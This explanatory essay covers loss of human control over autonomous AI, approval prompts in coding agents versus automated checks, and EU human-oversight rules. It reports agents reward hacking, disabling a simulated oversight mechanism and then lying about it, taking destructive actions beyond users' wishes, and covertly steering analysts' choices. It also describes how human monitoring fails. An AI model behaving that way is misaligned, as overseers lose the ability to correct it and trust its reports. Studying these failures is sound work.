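# Loss of human control over autonomous AI and the limits of process-based containment

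## What control over an autonomous AI means, and how processes are meant to keep it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that the people responsible for a system cannot reliably direct it, constrain it or stop it. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The report grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The worry stayed mostly theoretical as long as AI systems sorted, predicted or wrote things for a person to read and took no further action on their own.

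An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, browsing the web, sending messages or spending money. Its autonomy is how much it does between one human decision and the next, which depends largely on what people allow. A user can give a coding agent much more autonomy without changing the model, by letting it work through forty jobs overnight instead of having it ask before every command.

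The controls on such systems are mostly procedures. A person clicks to approve an action, a committee signs off a release, a company follows a safety policy it wrote itself, or a legislature requires companies to write one. Events between 2023 and 2026 tested all these kinds of procedure. Judging how well they worked requires a clearer idea of control than the everyday one, and some understanding of why companies and governments chose procedures.

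### Setting goals and getting them

Writers on loss of control seldom define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They propose that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition has roots in cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback in machines and animals. Under it, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does. A gambler who wins the lottery did not control the win, because it came by chance, and nobody can be in control of a plan to travel faster than light, because the goal is not plausibly attainable.

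Control in this sense has four requirements. People must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail or stop making sense. They must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, and to keep doing so as the world changes. They need enough different responses to handle whatever disturbs the plan, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, as does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the parts of an organisation must pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole.

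Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company with a fleet of trucks. Suppose the company replaces its dispatchers with an agent. The managers still set the overall goal of cheap and punctual delivery. The agent turns that goal into hundreds of smaller ones a day, deciding which depot closes early, which subcontractor gets the overflow, and which customer waits. The managers have the authority to change any of these smaller goals, but they cannot change one they have never seen. After two years, nobody in the office can plan a route by hand, so returning to human dispatch is no longer a plausible goal either.

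The loop weakens next. Managers used to hear from the dispatchers, and from drivers who rang to complain. Now they read the agent's own summary at eight in the morning. If the agent sent forty trucks to the wrong city at three, the loop still works, but five hours too late. Chin and colleagues list slow indicators and badly timed interventions among the ways a loop can fail. They also draw on Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good controller must have a model of the thing it controls. A manager who has no idea how the agent picks routes cannot predict what a correction will do.

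Autonomy weakens human control most by reducing the variety of responses a person can make. Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, showed how this variety limits control. Suppose D different disturbances can occur, and any one fixed response leads to a different result for each. A controller with R responses then cannot reduce the number of different results below D/R. A human dispatcher had dozens of responses, such as phoning a driver, swapping two loads or apologising to a customer. A manager who supervises an agent may have only two, approve and stop. The company wants one kind of outcome, but if a hundred kinds of disturbance can occur, two responses leave at least fifty.

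Even two may be too high a count. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. The stop button counts towards intrinsic variety. But if pressing it a week before Christmas would strand every parcel in the network, no manager will press it, so it doesn't count towards effective variety.

The remaining issue is the fit between goals. The company pays its drivers a bonus for reaching delivery targets, and some drivers will cut corners to get it. An agent with a target for on-time scans may find that scanning parcels at the depot door raises the score just as well as delivering them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well but misses the purpose. An agent with write access to the scanning records could do this alone, while a crooked dispatcher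 would have had to persuade forty drivers to take part.

Loss of control does not require a brilliant or hostile AI. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superhuman intelligence can cause this. They also hold that control is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. For example, a company's drivers may be in full control of their trucks while the company has lost control of its deliveries.

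Some theorists reject the vocabulary of control. Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but cannot command it. Chin and colleagues reply that a company which sets routes, bonuses and limits, and then gets its parcels delivered, has steered its drivers well enough for this to count as control. That seems right, and it also applies to regulators, who don't operate what they regulate either.

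The definition's drawback is that it concerns human goals in general, so it also covers cases in which an AI system does exactly what its owner tells it to and society still loses something. The narrower sense, whether the responsible people can direct, constrain or stop the system, is more useful for judging the controls on a particular agent. If they cannot, the four requirements can be used to explain why.

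### Degrees of loss, and loss without an event

Small losses of control happen all the time. Chin and colleagues include the case of an Air Canada chatbot that granted discounts against company policy. Officials who must decide which incidents a company has to report, or when to declare an emergency, need to distinguish such cases from catastrophes, but existing definitions give them little help. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of these definitions. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system behaving contrary to its instructions as a loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open whether people can recover control. Bengio and colleagues' international report reserves the term for cases where recovery is extremely costly or impossible. An agent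 that escapes its developer's control for a weekend and is then shut off at little cost would fit the Senate bill's definition, perhaps the European code's, and certainly not the international report's.

Stix and colleagues respond with degrees. They place twelve scenarios from the literature along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. Three regions result:

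- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and that people can contain fairly easily. They stay below the economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national in scale.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

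The Air Canada discounts would be a deviation. The scheme is less precise than a chart with twelve points suggests. It uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, and the researchers acknowledge that the scales from 0 to 100 are arbitrary and warn against reading the boundaries as exact. Still, it is useful to single out persistence, because a control is supposed to provide a way to interrupt harm.

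Stix and colleagues also argue that much of the danger depends on factors outside the model, which people can settle today without understanding its inner workings. These include the deployment context, since a malfunction is worse in a power grid than at a shop's help desk. They also include the system's affordances, meaning the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, and its permissions, meaning the actions people authorise it to take. Stix and colleagues recommend a long-standing principle from computer security, which is to give a system only what its task needs. They expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to grant more than that, and they doubt that better-behaved models would remove the problem, since a system with perfectly good goals can still malfunction.

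Loss of control can also happen gradually, rather than as a single event. As Chin and colleagues summarise their argument, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a civilisation that hands over work to AI step by step until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In this account, the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences because the incentives inside each favour the drift, without any AI system escaping or setting off an alarm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish similarly between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, and passive loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

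The distinction matters because most procedures apply at a particular moment, such as when a reviewer approves an action, an engineer shuts down a system or a company reports an incident. Gradual loss has no such moment. At the delivery company, reviewers might sensibly have approved every step towards the office where nobody can plan a route. Stix and colleagues leave this kind of disempowerment out of their taxonomy as too uncertain to place, which is fair for a chart of scenarios. This means a control can work against every scenario on their chart and do nothing about gradual loss.

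### How far autonomy has come

The most widely used measure of what AI agents can do alone is the 50% time horizon. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of their developers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and running AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

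The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled around every seven months, which is a little more than threefold a year.

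An agent with a horizon of 27 hours fails half of the jobs of that length, so it can't be trusted with them. The hours measure how long a skilled person would take, and the agent may need far less time. The measurements are also less certain for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the upper bound for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times. Of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. At the current pace, though, an error of a factor of two would change the date at which agents reach a given horizon by less than four months.

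A time horizon describes what an agent could do if people left it alone, not how long they actually do. People tend to leave agents alone for longer as the horizon grows, because stopping a capable agent every few minutes wastes most of its value. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days of skilled labour, and a supervisor who looks only at the end result must check all of it at once. Checking every step would avoid this, but the supervisor would then be delegating very little.

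Bengio and colleagues judged that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible and that current systems could not cause a loss of control under their demanding definition. They used evidence up to December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks of about half an hour. Their judgement about long tasks is now out of date, given METR's figures, but what they wrote about assurance has held up much better.

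### What science can and cannot promise

In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet offer "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. This is partly because developers train a model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output.

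Testing fills only some of the gap. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they find loopholes in the tests. In one laboratory experiment, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Because that instruction encourages such behavior, the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in real use. It does show that they can, and that asking an agent afterwards is a poor way to find out whether it did.

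In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026), forty scientists from every region of the world found no scientific guarantee that agents will not violate their instructions, and growing evidence that some already do. They also found that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel was sceptical of human oversight, the usual remedy, because nobody has yet turned it into a measurable requirement that specifies when a person intervenes, what that person can reverse and who answers for it. Adding a reviewer at the end of a workflow, or even at every step, does not automatically improve outcomes. The panel favours placing people where uncertainty is high, where context and ethical judgement matter, and where no automatic check exists.

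The two assessments are not fully independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the panel behind the other. Experts disagree about how likely disaster is. Bengio and colleagues report that some think extreme outcomes are plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The lack of a guarantee that control will hold does not mean disaster is likely, but it limits what legislators can do, whichever experts are right. Legislators can cap the lead in drinking water because laboratories can measure it, but they cannot write a credible cap on the probability that an agent will escape its constraints, because nobody can measure that probability.

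### Why governments prescribe procedures

Governments have roughly three ways to limit a danger. They can set a required result, such as a maximum amount of lead per litre. They can ban or require a particular thing, such as banning lead pipes or requiring a filter on every chimney. Or they can require a firm to study its own hazards, write a plan, train staff and keep records. This third approach is process-based control. It prescribes steps, such as review, testing, sign-off and reporting, and relies on them to produce the outcome. A company that uses AI agents has the same three options. It can require that no customer record be lost, remove the agent's access to the database, or require a person to approve each deletion.

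Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) is the classic analysis of the legal version. They sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which the government intervenes. Management-based rules apply while the firm is planning, technology rules when it acts, and performance rules to its output. Their examples come from food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals. They argue that management-based rules make most sense where firms differ too much for any single technology to suit them all and where the government would struggle to measure results. In those conditions, a firm knows far more about its own hazards than any official does, and a duty to plan makes it use that knowledge.

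Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, fits this description closely. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong in training and how the model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this information is never shared outside the company. Leading companies also run models internally that are more capable than any that outsiders can examine. The models change from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years, so any specific safeguard an official tried to require would already be out of date.

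In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a written policy that sets out which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A threshold is the point at which a framework requires stronger measures. Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

A duty to plan depends on a firm that is willing to follow its plan and someone able to check, a limitation Coglianese and Lazer saw long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In one of their cases, Massachusetts required factories to draw up plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out. That can work where planning reveals a saving, but it is much less promising where the plan calls for the firm to give up something it badly wants.

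An AI developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues class this as a market failure. Outside checks are also harder than in food safety, where an inspector who doubts a meat packer's plan can still test the meat. The United Nations panel found that AI companies largely design their own evaluations, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, few of which include a measure of their real-world effects.

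There are still reasons to keep procedures. A rule that requires a fixed result can't be enforced if nobody can measure that result. A ban requires agreement on what to ban, and it eliminates the benefits along with the danger. Procedures at least leave records, which may one day make better rules possible. But a procedure can look the same on paper whether or not it would work under strain.

Four questions help to tell the difference, and they apply as well to a button in a piece of software as to a statute.

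**Who can notice a problem?** Chin and colleagues call this the sensing part of the loop. It matters a great deal whether the person who is supposed to notice sees the agent's actions or only the agent's account of them, and whether anyone outside the company sees either.

Control over an autonomous AI depends partly on who can stop it and how fast. An agent can act much faster than a committee can meet. Authority to stop the system is also of little use without the technical means, and vice versa. An engineer who is able to shut it down may first need permission from someone who is asleep.

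The party responsible for stopping an AI may not want to, because stopping it could mean losing revenue, a lead over a competitor or just an evening's work. Some controls address this, for example through an outside body with its own powers. Others rely entirely on a promise by the party that would lose the most by keeping it.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Once the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are public, anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the weights. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman defines containment as the ability to limit a technology and, if necessary, shut it down at any stage of its development or use. A procedure inside one company cannot provide that once others have copies of the model.

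## Approval prompts in coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic explained in October 2025 that the original version could read files and run a few harmless commands, such as one that prints a line of text, without asking. The programmer had to click to approve most other operations. This approval step puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, because a person must approve an action before it happens.

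In August 2026, Anthropic gave that job to an automated check by default. It had already published two studies of how people handled the prompts, so this human check is unusually well documented from its introduction to its replacement.

### Why the agent asked

The prompts guarded against real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists some that happened inside the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. The agents were trying to help but took more initiative than their users wanted. A user who read the command before it ran could have rejected it.

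Approval prompts constantly interrupted users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls the original setting "purposefully conservative" and says that nobody could start a large task under it and walk away. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). One interviewee felt that the prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

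People who have to approve many mostly harmless actions start to read the prompts less carefully, which is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, users were accepting 93% of prompts by March 2026. Users who wanted fewer prompts could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can do little damage, or turn prompts off with a setting that has "dangerously" in its name. The sandbox cut prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and it is no longer fully isolated when a job needs network access.

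Many prompts also gave the reviewer very little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical prompt in commercial products shows a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file edits give people more to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, gives the example of a command that runs a setup script, which looks routine but executes whatever the script contains. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the reported cases. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt did not make clear what the command would do in 31. Some cases involved both.

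### Longer runs and more automatic approval

The first of the two studies, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), drew on millions of interactions. It measured Claude Code's work in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

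This growth stayed smooth across new model releases. Anthropic infers that users were also gaining trust and attempting bigger tasks, and that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people allowed them. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. The typical user in early 2026 was therefore still working in short exchanges, and only a small minority let the agent run unattended for long periods.

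People who had used the product more let it do more without asking. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start, which may explain part of the trend.

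Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. Those who approve each action beforehand seldom need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong.

Anthropic found a related pattern in its API, the interface through which customers build their own agents. It looked at single tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because the AI model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Complex jobs have more steps, so approving each one is less practical, and they probably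 attract more experienced users. Even so, people were least involved in the jobs with the most opportunities for error. However, only 0.8% of all the tool calls appeared irreversible.

Fewer interventions can also mean that an agent needs less correcting. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

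Independent surveys suggest that many users approved requests without reading them carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of those who answered the questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is higher because the answers were self-reported.

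Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% did so, against 67% of the others, a difference well within chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so code review would not catch it. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

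### One dangerous command per person

Usage records and surveys cannot show whether people refuse a command when they should. The second study, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), tested this directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

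The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which uses AI to judge actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The automated check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, raising the automated check's block rate by about half a percentage point.

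The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This fits the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats human attention as a limited resource. Asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking less often, because a reviewer who would read each of five requests may miss a malicious one among hundreds of harmless ones.

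Fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation, since people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Some of them may have already had a habit of approving prompts. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk and less reason to know which commands were out of place. Users with a real database at stake might well do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous.

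An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), suggests that much depends on the prompt. People from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of this overreach.

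Yan's participants had nothing real at stake either, so low stakes alone cannot explain Anthropic's 13.6%. They read a plain description of each action and its consequences, while Anthropic's testers saw commands. Yan's participants also had only 18 requests to review, more than a third of them objectionable. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but people can evidently do much better than 13.6% when the requests are few and clear.

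Even so, participants approved four in ten of the unrequested actions. In another of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions first and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. They were no stricter with 10 requests than with 18, although a session this short leaves little time for fatigue to build up.

Anthropic also reported in August that users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The 97% is not strong evidence of carelessness, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that the same users are willing to say no when they have something meaningful to read. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste,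 so the 39% does not show that they would spot a dangerous one.

### The switch to automated approval

Anthropic released automated approval as a preview on March 24, 2026, and made it generally available on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using the model through the API or another company's cloud still had to turn it on themselves. On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. By December, current versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code started in this mode unless a user or administrator chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists manual approval as an option and suggests it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

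Many users had already turned off some or all approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic staff told the developer Simon Willison (2026) that "almost every single person" at the company used automated approval.

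For users like these, the automated check was a clear improvement. But Anthropic had admitted in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for someone who read every command. At that time, the check missed about nine (17%) of 52 risky actions that agents had attempted inside the company. In August, the company still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

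The benefit of automated approval also depends on how much more an agent does once it no longer has to wait for people. In the August test, people missed 910 dangerous commands and the automated check missed 116. As an illustration rather than an estimate of real harm, suppose a company's agents attempt 1,053 dangerous commands a year under manual approval, and 910 get through. The company then switches to automated approval and gives the agents more work. If the number of attempts doubles, 232 get through. If it rises by a factor of 910/116, or about 7.8, then 910 get through, the same number as under manual approval.

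The break-even factor is the share of dangerous commands that people miss divided by the share that the automated check misses, so it depends heavily on who is reviewing. It would be about 8.6 for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, and about 3.7 for reviewers who caught 60%, as Yan's did with much easier material. If reviewers were as good as the automated check, the factor would be one, and any extra autonomy would leave them worse off. The calculation also treats all misses as equally harmful, though one deleted database can do more harm than a hundred lost scratch files.

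It is hard to say whether dangerous attempts could multiply nearly eightfold. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of automated approval submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion to code changes, they would increase by only 25%. But an agent that used to run for three hours a day under supervision and now runs around the clock works eight times as long. According to Inc. Russia's summary of an Anthropic report on the company's own workforce, agents' total working hours first exceeded employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Dangerous commands may not increase in proportion to hours, especially if newer models attempt fewer of them.

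Automated mode had a smaller advantage over manual approval in real sessions than in the test. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had consented. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Serious harm that nobody had asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automated ones, a ratio of about 2.6, compared with 7.8 in the test. Real users may be more careful than paid testers, or agents may attempt more dangerous actions when they run on their own, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The ratio may also not hold for general use, because the data cover only flagged sessions and users chose their own mode.

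Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and profits when people use it more. As the newsletter Latent Space noted about the February study, Anthropic has usage records that nobody else has. Anthropic also designed the August comparison and published it in the post that announced the new default. The independent surveys support its claim that people approve carelessly, but they do not test whether the automated check catches 89%.

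### Supervising a reliable machine

The difficulty long predates coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people supervise reliable machines badly even when they try hard. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Automating a plant leaves its operator with two main jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails, and makes the operator worse at both.

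Watching fails because attention is limited. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working properly, since the operator probably won't after a long period in which everything has gone well. Some plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approval prompt has the same weakness, because the user has to click but can do so without taking in the command.

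An operator who used to control the plant by hand and now only watches it gradually loses skill through disuse. Yet taking over usually demands more skill than normal, because something has gone wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time to do this.

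People also struggle to check a machine that decides better or faster than they do. If a company automates a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, it can hardly rely on the same judgement to catch the machine's errors. Bainbridge called this kind of checking an "impossible task". The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

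Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A similar concern applies to programming, because many of the people who now supervise coding agents learned their trade by writing code. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which Inc. Russia reported in December 2025, some feared losing the deeper skills of writing and checking code. Their fears are not a measurement of skill loss, but they match what Bainbridge predicted.

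Under the new default, the user sometimes has to take over too. If the automated check blocks an agent three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. By then the agent has repeatedly attempted actions the check flagged as risky, and the user may not have followed the work. A programmer has an advantage over a pilot, because the agent can usually wait while the programmer reads, whereas an aircraft has to stay in the air. Bainbridge's account therefore gives more reason to worry about whether programmers will notice a problem than about whether they can deal with it afterwards.

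### Less oversight, or oversight of a different kind

Anthropic reads the February figures as a sign that experienced users still supervise their agents, by watching and interrupting instead of approving each step. Two surveys give this reading some support. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69.2% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent. Interrupting is also an improvement by Ashby's measure of control, because it gives a person more ways to respond. A prompt offers little beyond yes and no, while someone who interrupts can explain what is wrong, narrow the task or propose another approach.

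Most interruptions, however, steer the work rather than prevent damage. The most common reason in Anthropic's data was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An interruption also has to come in time. A user who notices within ten seconds that an agent is taking the wrong approach loses little work, but ten seconds is too late to stop an irreversible deletion.

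The rise from 5% to 9% is also measured per turn. If experienced users have longer turns, each turn offers more opportunities to interrupt, so the higher rate need not mean that they watch more closely. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy compensated with other forms of oversight. Those developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

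Reviewing plans looks more promising, given that users reject 39% of them. A plan is short, comes before any damage, and concerns things the user understands. But a sensible plan can still lead to a dangerous command. For example, a user might approve a plan to "clean up old branches", and the agent might then delete branches on the shared server.

People may also judge plans less independently than they think. In an October 2026 experiment by Anthropic, 50 analysts worked with Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes how the researchers secretly set each agent to favour one of two reasonable options in each of four decisions about method. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence. When the agent argued against a preference they had already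 stated, they switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered a single task, with agents deliberately set up to take sides. Still, a reviewer who adopts the agent's reasoning this readily is a weak check on an agent whose reasoning is wrong.

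A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions back into prompts, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for participants who were asked to approve each action. Part of this gap may come from recruitment, since Yan added participants to this group later to make it larger. But the result does not support the hope that people will set firm limits if they can do so in advance.

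Both readings are therefore partly right. Users now supervise the direction of the work by reviewing plans and interrupting the agent, and this supervision may be better than before. They supervise individual dangerous actions less, and an automated check now does most of this for users who keep the default. This is probably safer for the many people who were barely reading the prompts. However, it also concentrates the risk, because a blind spot in the automated check affects every user who relies on it, whereas inattentive people miss different commands at different times. Few of the users who rely on the check keep the records that would reveal such a blind spot.

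In February, Anthropic argued against requiring a person to approve every action, saying this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells autonomous agents and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the independent surveys lend it support. The testers who approved 910 dangerous commands in the August test had all completed the required step. Any legal duty of human oversight has the same problem, because an inspector can easily verify that someone approved an action but not that the person understood it.

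## The EU's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee any AI system the Act classes as high-risk. No company has had to comply yet, because the EU postponed the requirement in 2026. For now, the evidence on whether the requirement can work comes from the wording of the law and from studies of people in similar oversight roles.

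### What the overseer must be able to do

The Act treats two kinds of system as high-risk. One is AI that is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of such a product. The other is AI intended for use in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and the courts. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants, which needs an overseer under the Act.

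*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. If a recruiter oversees a system that ranks job applicants, for example, the provider must enable the recruiter to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for malfunctions. The recruiter must also be able to interpret the ranking correctly, disregard or reverse it in a particular case, and stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

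The recruiter must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a modest demand, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it. All these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can do less where the risk is smaller.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts human oversight into three arrangements. People in the loop approve each decision, people on the loop monitor the system and handle exceptions, and people over the loop set goals and review overall results. Article 14 does not require any of these arrangements, and it sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this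 for police and border authorities.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

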